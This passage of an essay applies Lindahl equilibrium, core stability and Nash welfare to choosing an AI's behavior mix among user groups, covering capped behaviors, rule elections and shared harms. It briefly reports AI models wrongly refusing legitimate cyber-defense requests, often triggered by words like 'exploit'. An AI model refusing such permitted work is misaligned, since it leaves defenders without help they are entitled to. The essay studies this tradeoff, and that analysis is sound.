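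The altered rule has the same effect on the political posts. Suppose the AI uses policy C in 80% of cases and A in 20%, which is worth 0.64 to group 1 and 0.44 to group 2. All of group 2 and 69% of group 1 form a coalition and put their combined 0.81 of the influence into C. Under the usual rule, this is worth 0.447 to each member. Group 2's members gain, but group 1's members would refuse because 0.447 is much less than 0.64. The altered rule divides group 1's 0.447 by 0.69, because only 69% of the group is sharing it. The result is 0.65, slightly more than 0.64, so group 1's members join and the coalition blocks the original mix.

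This is the same arithmetic as in the test that lets people join a coalition in part, which only the Lindahl mix can pass. Here, some members of each group join fully instead of all members joining in part.

Florenzano and del Mercato justify the rule by crowding and congestion, which they say affect how people value most public goods. That is reasonable for a park or a road, and it could also apply to an AI's computing capacity, since each user gets more when fewer people share it. But policy C doesn't become more valuable to someone in group 1 because 31% of the group stayed behind, and a rule against helping with bombs doesn't protect a person any better when fewer people live under it. For the parts of an AI's behavior that are most clearly public, the altered rule singles out the Lindahl mix by assuming that sharing them reduces their value to each person, although they count as public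 goods because it doesn't.

Graziano and colleagues get a similar result in a model where people choose among whole projects. They build on the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin's idea of letting people join a coalition with any fraction of their resources. In their version, someone who joins with a third of their resources also pays only a third of their assigned share of a project's cost. Under some technical conditions, the outcomes that no such coalition can block are exactly the cost share equilibria for the assigned shares. They also prove that it is enough to check coalitions in which everyone takes part to some degree. But as with other contribution measures, a developer has to settle everyone's fractions before using the test.

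### When people care about their own contribution

Allouch keeps the usual kind of coalition but changes what people want. In his model, people get a *warm glow*, meaning they value their own contribution to a public good as well as the total. He cites the economist James Andreoni's observation that someone who gives $100 to a charity that collects millions is probably not thinking about how that $100 affects the total.

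Allouch assumes that once other people contribute more than a certain amount, each person cares only about their own contribution and their own private consumption. In a large population, contributing is then like buying any private good, and the reasoning for markets applies again. The core eventually shrinks toward a version of Lindahl equilibrium in which each person has one price for their own contributions and another for everyone else's. Allouch notes that without some such limit on the benefits of size, the core "may well expand".

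The assumption could fit people who volunteer to rate an AI's answers or write test questions for it, if they enjoy helping and the developer already has plenty of ratings and questions. It doesn't fit a dispute over political posts. Group 2 objects to policy A because of what the AI writes for other people, and nothing suggests the group would stop caring once there were enough posts. If people cared only about their own part in shaping the AI, they would have no reason to argue over how the AI behaves.

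### What remains to be decided

Asymptotic satiation is the most realistic of these conditions for a shared AI, at least for improvements that cost money. Few users would notice the difference between 10,000 and 20,000 hours of checking by medical experts, or pay much for it. With enough users, each person's bill would then be so small that most would have little reason to bargain over it.

The condition doesn't help with behavior mixes, which are probably where the harder disputes will arise. The fractions of a mix sum to 1 however many people share the AI, so the total never grows to a point where people lose interest in more. The case of influence is closer to strict nonsatiation, since people have no reason to hold any of it back. But Conley's version requires everyone to keep wanting more of every public good, and group 2 gets nothing from policy A. The two groups can still disagree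 about how to use their influence, even though both contribute all of it.

Stability does rule out some divisions, including a few that seem fair. *Core and value for a public-goods economy* (Aumann, Gardner and Rosenthal, 1977) gives an example with a continuum of people in which the Shapley value is outside the core. A developer who used the Shapley value to divide costs could therefore lose a coalition of users, even though it always gives a stable result in a large market for private goods.

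Other rules also pass the test but set different contributions from Lindahl's. Buchholz, Haupt and Peters show that an efficient outcome is in the core if everyone bears the same burden, measured as before by how much of the public good each person would give up to avoid contributing. Suppose two people have equal incomes, one with utility x × G and the other, who values the public good much less, with utility x × G^(1/8). The second person pays 11.1% of their income under Lindahl's prices and 8.6% under equal burdens. Neither person could do better alone under either rule.

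Adding users therefore won't settle whether the AI should write the most persuasive political post in 11% of cases or 27%. Both mixes would still be stable with ten times as many people, so the developer has to persuade both groups to accept another principle, such as the axioms that single out the Nash solution.

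## Behaviors with upper limits and all-or-nothing choices

The case for the Nash solution has so far assumed that the AI could follow any policy in every case, but many behaviors have an upper limit. Medical experts can check only as many answers as their working hours allow, and an AI can add the best objection to a political post (policy C) only where a serious objection exists. Laws and safety rules can also set limits.

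An upper limit on one behavior can help one group and hurt another. Suppose the AI can find a good objection for only 80% of political posts. For the other 20%, it has to use policy A (the most persuasive post) or policy B (the neutral list of arguments), and maximizing Nash welfare assigns all of them to A. Group 1's utility rises from 0.6 to 0.64, and group 2's falls from 0.489 to 0.44. Group 1 therefore has a reason to exaggerate the technical problems with the compromise, and group 2 should ask for evidence of them.

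### How a limit can make the Nash solution unstable

That mix is still in the core, but with other limits the Nash solution can fall outside it. Kroer and Peters give a counterexample, which we rescale and apply to expert checking. Three groups each hold a third of the influence over how experts divide their time. Groups 1 and 2 want medical answers checked. Group 1 also wants legal answers checked, group 2 also wants tax answers checked, and group 3 wants only school science. Each group values all the topics it wants equally and the others at zero. Only doctors can check medical answers, and they are available for half of the total time.

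| Division of time | Medical | Legal | Tax | Science | Utility of group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindahl and Nash, if there were no limit | 0.667 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Nash with the limit | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lindahl with the limit | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.333 |
| Another Lindahl equilibrium with the limit | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.333 |

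The limit frees a sixth of the time, and the Nash solution gives all of it to group 3. Groups 1 and 2 can block this. Together they hold two thirds of the influence, so they can assign half of the time to medical answers and a twelfth each to legal and tax answers. Each group would then get 0.583 instead of 0.5.

Under the Nash solution, group 3 gets half of the experts' time with a third of the influence, only because the other two groups happen to agree about medical answers. The solution still looks fair, since all three groups get 0.5. Time spent on the shared topic counts toward both groups' utility in the product, so both count as well served and the next hour goes to group 3. Kroer and Peters note that the Nash solution is always within a factor of two of the core, which limits the damage.

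### A calculation that respects the limits

Kroer and Peters solve the problem by choosing contributions instead of choosing the mix directly. They use the same function that explains why proportional response works and add the limits as constraints. With b_ij for participant i's contribution to behavior j, and x_j for the total contributed to it, the program is:

maximize the sum over participants and behaviors of b_ij × (log v_ij − log(b_ij / x_j)), subject to

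- participant i's contributions add up to no more than B_i
- x_j is no more than the limit on behavior j
- no contribution is negative

As before, the first term rewards people for contributing to behaviors they value, and the second rewards them for contributing jointly. Participants can contribute only to behaviors they value, so none of group 1's influence can go to school science. In the example, each of groups 1 and 2 contributes 0.25 to medical answers and has 0.083 left for its own topic.

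The values need rescaling first so that every positive value is above 1. Otherwise log v_ij could be negative, and the program might leave influence unused even though someone wanted to use it. Rescaling does no harm, because the units cancel out.

Kroer and Peters prove that every solution of this program is a Lindahl equilibrium. Since the program always has a solution, an equilibrium always exists, even with limits and with people who value some behaviors at zero, two cases that Foley's proof didn't cover. Fain and colleagues asked in 2016 whether a computer could find the equilibrium efficiently when there are limits. The result shows that it can get within any error ε in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem and with log(1/ε), so high precision takes little extra computation. The approximate answer may exceed the total budget by ε, and no coalition can make all its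 members better off by more than ε.

Kroer and Peters also ran the program on Pabulib, a collection of real votes on city budgets. The slowest was a vote in Warsaw with 14,897 voters and 134 projects, which took a standard solver 822 seconds, or 1,489 including the time to write out the problem. The program needs a variable for every participant and every behavior that participant values, so a developer with a billion users would have to group them or take a sample. Kroer and Peters don't know of a simple round-by-round procedure like proportional response for this case.

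Limits can also represent diminishing returns. Suppose group 2 cares a lot about having policy B in the first tenth of cases and much less about the rest. The developer can treat the first tenth as one behavior with a limit of 0.1 and a high value, and the remainder as another with a lower value. Kroer and Peters show that the resulting mix is in the core, under a condition that holds if everyone values enough behaviors to fill the whole mix. They don't show that it is a Lindahl equilibrium, because a participant's price may differ between parts of the same behavior.

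### Who pays for the popular behavior

With limits, there can be several Lindahl equilibria that differ in how well off people are. In the last row of the table, group 1 contributes a third of the influence spent on checking medical answers and group 2 contributes two thirds. Group 1 then has more influence left for legal answers, and group 2 has none left for tax answers. Neither group can buy anything better at its own prices, because both would like more medical checking but the limit prevents it.

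The program rules out this lopsided equilibrium. When a behavior is at its upper limit, people can pay less for it than it is worth to them, and the program gives everyone who supports the behavior the same proportional discount. Groups 1 and 2 therefore split the cost of medical checking equally. This seems fair here, but it is a further choice that the definition of Lindahl equilibrium doesn't require.

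In *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election*, Goel, Jiang and Zhou (2026) reach the same kind of solution by correcting the Nash product. They give each behavior a weight of 1, except that a behavior at its limit may have a lower weight. In the example, medical answers get a weight of one half. The Lindahl mix with equal discounts then maximizes the weighted product without the limit as a constraint, although other mixes tie with it. Each group contributes in proportion to its weighted benefit. Group 1 contributes 0.25 to medical answers and 0.083 to legal ones, which exactly equals its weighted benefit from each.

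To prove that such weights exist, Goel and colleagues imagine a game. One player chooses the mix that maximizes the weighted product. Each behavior also has its own player, who lowers the behavior's weight if the mix exceeds that behavior's limit and raises the weight to 1 if the mix falls short of it. The game has an equilibrium, where the limits hold. The proof covers only approvals, where each behavior is worth 1 or 0 to each person, and it assumes that every group approves of more than its own share could cover. Goel and colleagues also show that any such solution solves Kroer and Peters's program.

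### Influence that nobody wants to use

Some limits are so low that an equilibrium leaves influence unused. In Kroer and Peters's example that separated the weak core from the strict core, the first participant had 0.5 of the influence but valued only project 1, which could receive at most 0.25. If nobody puts influence into a project they don't value, the first participant uses 0.25 and the second puts 0.5 into project 2, so 0.25 of the total influence of 1 goes unused.

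Other prices would use the whole budget. If the first participant paid a third of the price of project 2 and the second paid two thirds, project 2 would get 0.75. The first participant would be paying for something they don't value, but they would lose nothing because their remaining influence has no other use. If they valued project 2 even slightly, every equilibrium would use the full budget, so a tiny change in reported values can move a quarter of the budget.

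Kroer and Peters give a condition that rules this out, which they call *cap-sufficiency*. For each participant, add up the limits on all the behaviors that participant values. Then add up the influence of everyone who values at least one of those behaviors, including the participant. The first total must be at least as large as the second:

sum of limits on behaviors i values ≥ sum of influence of everyone who shares a valued behavior with i

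The first participant fails this condition because 0.25 is less than 0.5. The condition always holds if there are no upper limits, if everyone values every behavior at least a little, or if each participant values enough behaviors to fill the whole mix. When it holds, an equilibrium in which nobody spends influence on behaviors they don't value uses all the influence and is in the strict core.

The fractions of a behavior mix must sum to 1, so if the condition fails, the developer needs a separate rule for the leftover cases. In the example, the obvious choice is to give them to project 2.

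### Choosing whole rules

A written specification either contains a rule or it doesn't. Suppose a developer asks participants to choose ten rules from a long list of proposals. Each participant approves any number of proposals and wants as many of those as possible among the final ten. This is a committee election in which the rules are the candidates.

The core test entitles a coalition to one rule for every tenth of the participants it contains. The coalition blocks the chosen ten rules if it can name a set of rules within that limit, and every member approves of more rules in that set than in the chosen ten.

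*Computation of Approximately Stable Committees in Approval-based Elections* (Gao, Sun and Vondrák, 2025) gives a small example of how this protects minorities. Five people choose three rules. Three people approve rules a, b and c, and the other two approve d and e. If the group chooses the most popular rules, a, b and c, the two people in the minority can block the choice by proposing d, because they make up 40% of the group and a third is enough to claim one rule. The set a, b and d is stable.

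For years nobody knew whether every such election has a stable outcome, so researchers looked for approximate ones. They weakened the test in two ways:

- *By size*: a coalition needs some multiple of the usual number of people before it can block.
- *By utility*: a coalition blocks only if each member's utility would rise by more than some factor.

In 2022 Munagala and three colleagues proved two results of the utility type. One guaranteed a factor of 9.27 when the values of separate rules add up. Their method starts from a Lindahl equilibrium in which each rule has a limit of 1. Nobody knew how to compute that equilibrium efficiently, so their polynomial-time version guaranteed only a factor of 67.37. Kroer and Peters's program computes the equilibrium efficiently, so the 9.27 method now runs in polynomial time.

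### Rounding fractions into rules

The Lindahl equilibrium might include 0.6 of one rule and 0.4 of another, so the developer has to round. The difficulty is that a participant who loses a single approved rule may become willing to join a blocking coalition. Gao and colleagues deal with this in stages:

1. Compute a Lindahl equilibrium for a smaller number of rules than the final set will contain.
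2. Multiply each rule's fraction by at least 2, up to a maximum of 1, and draw rules at random with those probabilities. The draws are linked so that the total number is fixed, but each participant's number of approved rules varies like a series of independent coin flips.
3. Set aside the participants who now have at least as many approved rules as the equilibrium gave them.
4. Add rules that many of the nearly satisfied participants approve.
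5. Repeat the process for those who are still dissatisfied, using the remaining places.

This produces, in polynomial time, a set of rules that is stable by size within a factor of 3.651. The best factor that followed from earlier published results was 16. With ten rules, a factor of 16 guarantees nothing, because a coalition would need 160% of the participants to claim even one rule. With a factor of 3.651, a coalition needs about 37% of the participants to claim one rule, instead of 10%, so the developer can still ignore some large minorities.

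A developer could avoid rounding by choosing the rules by a lottery that includes each one with its equilibrium probability. The lottery would treat people fairly on average, but the single draw that took effect might not. *Best-of-Both Worlds Proportionality in Structured Committee Elections* (2026) proves that, even when opinions line up along a single scale, no voting rule can always keep the averages within a factor of less than two of the core while also ensuring that every possible draw passes a basic test of proportional representation.

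### The core is never empty for approval votes

In September 2026, Becker and colleagues proved that every approval-based committee election has an outcome in the core. A computer can find such an outcome in polynomial time, so the developer in the illustration no longer needs an approximation.

The question had been open since 2017. By 2025 researchers had proved that a stable outcome exists in every election with up to eight seats or up to 15 candidates. *The Deterministic Hare Core Is Nonempty for Nine-Seat Approval Elections* (2026) extended the seat limit to nine, and Goel and colleagues proved the same result for elections with up to eight voters. In late 2025 Ratip Emin Berker and colleagues used automated reasoning to look for elections with an empty core. They settled some special cases but left the general question open.

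The AI model GPT-6 Astra found both the voting rule and the proof in a long session with Becker and colleagues, who had hoped only for a better approximation. It first rounded a Lindahl equilibrium to reach an approximation factor of about 2.065, then found the exact result after more prompting. Becker and colleagues suggested aiming for a stronger version of the core, in which people can partly join a coalition, and rewrote the proof for human readers. The proof checker Lean has confirmed that a core outcome always exists.

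The new rule builds on *proportional approval voting*, which Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895. Under Thiele's rule, a voter's first approved winner adds 1 to the score, the second adds 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. These sums grow roughly like a logarithm, so the rule is closely related to Nash welfare. It can fail for the same reason, because each candidate can be elected only once, which is an upper limit of 1. In an example from Becker and colleagues with four voters and eight seats, Thiele's rule may elect two candidates whom the first two voters both approve and give the remaining six seats to the other two voters. The first two voters are half of the electorate, so they could claim four seats and have three approved winners each instead of two.

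The new rule chooses payments along with the winners. Each voter has a budget of 1, and a seat costs the number of voters divided by the number of seats. A set of winners is stable if there are payments that meet four conditions:

1. Each voter divides their budget between approved winners and a reserve.
2. No voter pays more for any winner than they keep in reserve.
3. The supporters of each losing candidate have less in reserve, in total, than a seat costs.
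4. No winner collects more than a seat costs.

Suppose the five people choose three rules, a, b and d, and each rule costs 5/3. Each of the three people in the majority pays 1/3 for a and 1/3 for b, and keeps 1/3. The other two each pay 1/2 for d and keep 1/2. The supporters of c have a total reserve of 1, as do the supporters of e, so neither group can afford another rule. No chosen rule collects more than 1. All four conditions therefore hold. If the rules were a, b and c instead, the two minority voters would have nothing to pay for, and their total reserve of 2 would be more than enough for d.

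The conditions guarantee stability. Suppose a coalition proposes a set of rules it prefers, and we charge each member their old payment for any current winner in the set and their whole reserve for each new rule they approve. Each member gains more approved rules than they give up, and a reserve is at least as large as any payment, so each member's bill is at least 1. But by the third and fourth conditions, the bills add up to less than the proposed rules cost, so the coalition is too small to claim them.

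Among the payments that meet the other three conditions, the rule favors those that spread each voter's budget as evenly as possible. If the supporters of a losing candidate could afford a seat, swapping that candidate in for some winner would raise the score, so a set with the highest score also meets the third condition. Finding the highest score is NP-hard, but a computer can make swaps one at a time and stop when no single swap raises the score by more than a small amount. Testing an arbitrary set of rules for stability is also hard in general, so a developer should use this method to choose the rules rather than choose them another way and test them afterward.

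The theorem also shows that a version of Lindahl equilibrium exists for whole rules. Under *Lindahl priceability*, each person has a price for every candidate, nobody can buy a set they prefer to the winners within their budget, and the prices for each candidate sum to no more than the cost of a seat. Every outcome of the new voting rule meets this definition and a stricter one, in which a voter's price for a winner they approve is never higher than their price for a loser they approve. Becker and colleagues credit Berker's group with showing that Lindahl priceability is stronger than the core, so some outcomes in the core have no such prices.

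Goel and colleagues had proposed another approach, which applies their weights to Thiele's rule. They conjectured that suitable weights always exist. A proof would also have shown that the core is never empty. Their method found such weights for the real elections they tried, but it isn't guaranteed to succeed.

### Different costs, different values and rankings

Approval votes give all approved rules the same value, but one rule may matter far more to a participant than another. Rules may also differ in length, and so take up more or less of a specification's word limit. *Core Up-To-One for Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities* (Skowron, 2026) extends Becker and colleagues' proof to such cases, with a slightly weaker guarantee. If each participant's value for each rule lies between 0 and 1, a coalition can block only if every member would gain at least 1.

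This is a strong guarantee if we scale each participant's values so that their favorite rule is worth 1. For any coalition and any proposal that fits within its share of the budget, at least one member would either get less than twice as much utility from the proposal as from the chosen set, or get more utility from the chosen set plus their favorite rule than from the proposal. That improves greatly on the factor of 9.27, although Skowron doesn't say how long the method takes to compute.

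Rankings are harder because the core can be empty. Suppose six people choose three rules, so any two of them can claim one. Each person cares only about their highest-ranked rule in the final set. The first three people rank rules P, Q and R at the top, in these orders:

- person 1: P, Q, R
- person 2: Q, R, P
- person 3: R, P, Q

The other three people rank three different rules at the top in the same circular way. No choice is stable, because with only three places, one trio gets at most one of its rules, and two of its members can then claim another rule they both prefer. If the first trio gets only P, persons 2 and 3 prefer R. If it gets only Q, persons 1 and 3 prefer P, and if it gets only R, persons 1 and 2 prefer Q.

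*Ordinal Lindahl Equilibrium for Voting*, by Haoyu Song and Thanh Nguyen, adapts Lindahl's idea to these cases. Prices alone may not produce agreement, because a tiny price change can make a voter switch to a completely different package. Song and Nguyen therefore give each voter a random income, so that a small price change only slightly changes the probability that the voter can afford a package. They also require agreement only on the parts of the outcome with a positive price. With these changes, an equilibrium always exists.

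From this equilibrium they derive an outcome that is stable by size within a factor of 6.24, improving on the previous 32 for general preferences. With ten rules, a coalition would still need 62% of the participants to claim one rule, and no coalition could claim two. No method can guarantee a factor below 2. Song and Nguyen can compute an outcome with a factor of 11.6, but this guarantees nothing for ten rules, because a coalition would need 116% of the participants to claim one. The computation time grows polynomially with the number of rival packages. That number can be enormous, since there are about 75 billion ways to choose ten rules from 60, but the calculation is manageable for simpler ballots that rank individual rules.

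A lottery can give better protection to most people. In one version, each voter has at least a 63% chance of being in a protected group, in which a blocking coalition needs twice the usual number of people. In another, the chance is 95% and the coalition needs four times the usual number.

Song and Nguyen also apply their model to written statements produced by a language model, with length as the cost. They assume that people can merge two statements into one that everybody likes at least as much as either, and whose length is at most their combined length. This assumption is reasonable for a list of topics that an AI should cover. It is less plausible for a specification, because adding a strict rule to a permissive draft can make it worse for the people who liked the draft.

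## Behaviors that harm some of the people affected

So far, we have assumed that no policy has negative value for any participant. But sometimes every available policy harms somebody, and the developer can only choose who is harmed. For example, if an AI that helps with computer security refuses everything that looks like an attack, it turns away people who are defending their own systems. If it is more willing to help, it will sometimes help an attacker.

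Wrongful refusals are common. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorized cyber defense competition. The models refused to help in 12.2% of them, and the most safety-focused model refused in 19.5%. The models refused prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as prompts with the same meaning without those words. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measured both wrongful refusals and harmful compliance for prompts about different racial, religious, gender and disability groups. It found gaps in protection that don't show up in overall averages.

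Cookson and colleagues call behaviors that harm some of the people affected *public bads*. Suppose company security teams and small shops each have half the influence over the AI. The strict policy does 1 unit of harm to the teams and 0 to the shops, because the teams can't get help. The permissive policy does 0 units of harm to the teams and 1 to the shops, because attackers can get help. As with values, the harm from a mix is the average of the harms from its policies.

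### Why a minus sign isn't enough

Maximizing Nash welfare can select a more harmful behavior when utilities are negative, because the product of two negative utilities grows as either becomes more negative. Suppose the developer also has a badly made filter that turns away every defender and still helps every attacker. It gives each side a utility of −1, so the product is 1. An even mix of the strict and permissive policies gives each side −0.5, for a product of 0.25, so maximizing the product would select the filter even though it is worse for both sides.

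Minimizing the product is no better, because the product is zero whenever one side is unharmed, however much the other side is harmed. The developer could instead add a constant to every utility to make them all positive, but the outcome would then depend on the constant.

### Prices for bearing a harm

With goods, an influence share is what a participant may spend. With harms, it becomes what a participant must earn, and they earn it by putting up with behaviors they dislike. A personal price is now a credit for bearing one unit of a behavior. Cookson and colleagues define a Lindahl equilibrium for public bads by three conditions, stated here for shares that may be unequal:

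1. At their own prices, the mix earns each participant at least their share.
2. No participant could earn that much from behaviors that cost them less. A participant who bears no cost also couldn't earn it from a smaller total amount of costless behavior.
3. The participants' prices for each behavior in the mix sum to 1. For a behavior outside the mix, they sum to 1 or more.

The inequalities for spending and prices are the reverse of those for goods. For anyone who bears a cost, the price formula has the same form as before, with costs in place of values:

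p_ij = B_i × c_ij / c_i(x)

In an even mix of strict and permissive, the teams' cost is 0.5, so their price for the strict policy is 0.5 × 1 / 0.5 = 1. The AI is strict in half the cases, which earns them their share of 0.5. The same is true of the shops and the permissive policy.

The second part of condition 2 corrects an earlier definition by Tao and Zheng (2025), in *Fisher Meets Lindahl*. Unless every increase in a behavior adds to everyone's cost, their definition guarantees only that no other mix would make everyone better off. Cookson and colleagues give an example in which two participants have costs of 0 and 3 under one policy, and 0 and 4 under another. Under the earlier definition, always using the second policy can be an equilibrium, although switching to the first would help one participant and hurt nobody.

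Even the corrected definition usually allows several equilibria. For the security AI, the even mix, always being strict, and always being permissive are all equilibria. Cookson and colleagues prove that an equilibrium with a single policy always exists. Such an equilibrium can put the whole burden on one side.

Economists had already found multiple equilibria for chores that people divide among themselves. *Competitive division of a mixed manna* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2017) showed that the equilibria for chores are critical points of the product of people's disutilities among efficient outcomes. Small changes have no first-order effect on the product at these points, which need not be its maximum. *Algorithms for Competitive Division of Chores* (Brânzei and Sandomirskiy, 2019) gives an example in which two people divide two chores and the second person has to earn twice as much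 as the first. In one equilibrium, each does one chore. In another, the first person also does a quarter of the second person's chore.

A better definition probably wouldn't remove the ambiguity, because *The Nash rationing problem* (Mariotti and Villar, 2005) proves that no rule that always gives a single answer satisfies the obvious translation of Nash's axioms from gains to losses.

Cookson and colleagues narrow the choice to *zero-respecting* equilibria, in which nobody earns credit for a behavior that doesn't harm them. Everyone must then bear some harm, so the even mix is the only equilibrium left for the security AI.

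### Two tests to replace the core

An outcome is in the core if no coalition could do better with its own share of the influence. But a coalition can't separate its share of a public harm from everyone else's. If the security teams make the AI permissive, the shops suffer too.

The rule that scales utilities by the size of the coalition fails here. The teams could propose the policy already in use and count only half its cost, so they would seem to gain by changing nothing. Every mix harms somebody, so somebody could always block it this way. With private chores, the solution is to make a departing coalition do all the chores itself before scaling down its costs, but a coalition may have no way to take on the whole burden of a public harm.

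Cookson and colleagues propose two replacements. The *bounded externality core* limits what a coalition may do to outsiders. Suppose a coalition with share b proposes a mix that leaves each outsider with at most α times their current cost. The coalition blocks if each member's new cost is at most

(1 − (1 − b) × α) / b

times their current cost, and at least one person, inside or outside the coalition, does strictly better than their limit. The less harm the proposal does to outsiders, the more its members' own costs may rise.

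Suppose the AI is strict in 60% of cases, so the harm to the teams is 0.6. They could propose that it always be strict. The shops would then be unharmed, so α = 0 and the teams' limit is twice their current harm, or 1.2. Their new harm would be 1, so they block. The teams' complaint is reasonable, though it seems odd to object to a harm by proposing more of it. The whole burden would be a harm of 1, so a fair half would be 0.5, and they are bearing 0.6.

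The *completion core* applies the more careful version of the fixed-budget rule to costs. A coalition chooses the policy in its own cases and assumes that each member gets their worst policy in the rest. It blocks if this would still lower at least one member's cost without raising any other member's. If the AI is strict in 60% of cases, the teams could make their half permissive and assume that the other half is strict. Their cost would be 0.5 instead of 0.6, so they block under this test too. Only the even mix passes either test.

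The assumption that outsiders do their worst is cautious. Chander and Tulkens (2006) point out in *The Core of an Economy With Multilateral Environmental Externalities* that a core for problems of cross-border pollution has to specify how outsiders behave. They prove that the core is not empty under a different assumption, which they consider plausible.

### When Lindahl equilibrium works for harms

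The even mix passes both tests because each side has a policy that burdens it alone. Cookson and colleagues, following Mariotti and Villar, call this condition *axes-cutting*. It requires that, for every participant, some policy harms only that participant.

Under this condition, a zero-respecting equilibrium always exists, and every such equilibrium is in both cores. With n equal participants, nobody suffers more than 1/n of the harm their worst policy would cause them. One equilibrium comes from maximizing the product of the participants' harms among efficient mixes only, which excludes options like the bad filter. Cookson and colleagues give a polynomial-time method that approximates an equilibrium by solving a series of linear programs.

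### How a larger group can suffer more

Now suppose security students join, and the teams, the students and the shops each have a third of the influence. The strict policy lowers the utility of the teams and the students by 1 each. No policy harms only the students, so the condition fails. The example is from Cookson and colleagues, with the groups relabeled.

| How often the AI is strict | Cost to teams and to students, each | Cost to shops | Lindahl equilibrium? | In the bounded externality core? | In the completion core? |
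|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 0 | Yes | No | No |
| 2/3 of cases | 0.667 | 0.333 | Yes, zero-respecting | Yes | No |
| 1/3 of cases | 0.333 | 0.667 | No | No | Yes |
| Never | 0 | 1 | Yes | No | No |

The zero-respecting equilibrium makes the AI strict in two thirds of cases, even though the people harmed by strictness hold two thirds of the influence. If 99 equal groups suffered from refusals and one from attacks, the AI would be strict 99% of the time. This happens because each share of influence becomes an obligation to bear harm, so a larger group has to bear more.

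That makes sense if the members of a group can take turns. Suppose the AI could protect the shops by turning away only the teams or only the students. The equilibrium would then use three policies equally often. Either the teams or the students would face wrongful refusals in two thirds of cases, but each would face them in only one third. Under the original strict policy, both are wrongly refused at the same time, yet the equilibrium still makes the AI strict in two thirds of cases.

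The students would also have been better off staying out. The AI was strict in half of the cases before they joined and in two thirds afterward, because their arrival added to the defenders' burden.

A developer would also have trouble keeping the AI at this equilibrium. Recalculating the weights in the AI's objective corrects drift for goods but makes it worse for harms, because each person's weight is now B_i / c_i(x), so people who suffer more get less weight. If the AI drifts to being strict in 70% of cases, the prices sum to 0.95 for the strict policy and 1.11 for the permissive policy. An AI that minimizes the weighted costs would then become even stricter.

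In other cases, no zero-respecting equilibrium exists. Suppose one policy harms the first participant by 1 and the second by 2, while another harms them by 0 and 3. In the only Lindahl equilibrium, the AI always follows the second policy, so the second participant bears all the harm.

### What no rule can guarantee

These failures can also occur without prices. Cookson and colleagues show that two plausible axioms conflict with a modest protection for individuals called *individual fair share*. With three equal participants, it requires that nobody be worse off than if their favorite policy applied in a third of cases and their worst in the rest. Picking a participant at random and letting them choose the policy would guarantee everyone at least this much.

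One axiom is symmetry. If there are three policies and each does 1 unit of harm to a different participant, the AI should use them equally often, so everyone bears 1/3 of a unit. The other is a consistency axiom like Gul and Pesendorfer's. If a rule accepts certain harms in one problem, it should accept them in any problem that still allows them and offers nothing better.

Suppose there are only two policies. One costs the first participant 1 and the others nothing, and the other costs everyone 1/3. Both sets of costs were already possible in the symmetric problem, so this problem offers nothing better. The rule must therefore allow the policy that costs everyone 1/3 to be used all the time. But this is the worst policy for the second and third participants, and individual fair share would limit the cost to each of them to 2/9.

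This conflict alone is a weak reason to give up consistency. If the costs are comparable, spreading the harm evenly seems at least as fair as sometimes putting all of it on one person. The students' case is a stronger reason. Cookson and colleagues prove that any rule that satisfies both axioms, and whose outcome doesn't depend on the units of cost, will sometimes make a participant worse off for joining.

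### Flipped-MNW

Cookson and colleagues' alternative keeps symmetry and drops consistency. *Flipped-MNW* (for "maximum Nash welfare") converts each cost into a value by measuring how much better a policy is than the participant's worst one:

value of a policy = cost of the participant's worst policy − cost of this policy

It then maximizes Nash welfare as if the behaviors were goods. For the security AI, the teams and the students value the permissive policy at 1 and the strict one at 0, and the shops do the reverse. The AI is therefore permissive in two thirds of cases and strict in one third.

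The outcome is always in the completion core, so it gives everyone their individual fair share. Joining never makes a participant worse off. Because the converted problem is an ordinary one about goods, a developer can compute the mix with proportional response and check it by adding up the prices.

Flipped-MNW lacks some of the protection that Lindahl equilibrium provides when people can divide a burden. Suppose, in an example adapted from Cookson and colleagues, that three teams have to review two batches of disturbing AI outputs. The burden of reviewing the first batch alone would be 1 for team 1, 1 for team 2 and 6 for team 3. For the second batch, it would be 5, 6 and 6. Flipped-MNW assigns the first batch to team 2, 90% of the second to team 3 and the rest to team 1. Team 3's burden is then 5.4, which is more than 4, a third of its burden if it reviewed everything. Teams 2 and 3 could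 block this division under the core test for private chores.

The outcome also depends on the worst policy on the list, even if nobody would choose it. Suppose the developer adds to the security example a filter that harms every group by 2. A policy's value to each group is now 2 minus the harm it does to that group, and the AI should never be strict, whereas before it was strict in a third of cases. Anyone who can add such policies can therefore change the result, so the developer should first remove every policy it wouldn't seriously consider.

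### Choosing between the models

The choice depends partly on what participants would have without the AI. If every policy leaves them at least as well off as that, the methods for goods apply directly. If every policy leaves somebody worse off, the developer is dividing harms. When a policy helps some people and hurts others, measuring each participant's value relative to their worst policy still avoids negative values.

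For the political posts, the choice makes no difference. Each group's worst policy is already worth 0 to it, so if we restate the values as costs and apply Flipped-MNW, we get the same mix of one ninth A and eight ninths C.

When a behavior causes harm, the developer also has to ask whether people can divide the burden. Reviewing disturbing outputs is a private chore, because one team's work spares the others, so the equilibrium for chores suits it well. If the harm is public but for each participant there is a policy that burdens only them, a zero-respecting Lindahl equilibrium is a good choice. A strict security policy harms all defenders together, so Flipped-MNW is the better choice.

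Developers should also make clear what the shares mean. A developer who tells users that they hold a third of the say shouldn't treat that third as an amount of harm they have to accept. Cookson and colleagues leave open whether one rule could work well both for burdens that people can divide and for burdens that they can't.

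## False reports and staying outside the arrangement

Every method so far, for goods and for harms, relies on what people say a policy is worth to them. Suppose group 1 says that policy C (the persuasive post with the best objection included) is worth 0.50 to it, when the true value is 0.55. The AI then uses policy A (the most persuasive post) in 20% of cases instead of 11%, which benefits group 1 at group 2's expense.

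| Group 1's reported value for C | Resulting mix | True utility of group 1 | Utility of group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (honest) | 11% A, 89% C | 0.600 | 0.489 |
| 0.50 | 20% A, 80% C | 0.640 | 0.440 |
| 0.46 | 26% A, 74% C | 0.667 | 0.407 |
| 0.44 | 60% A, 40% B | 0.600 | 0.400 |

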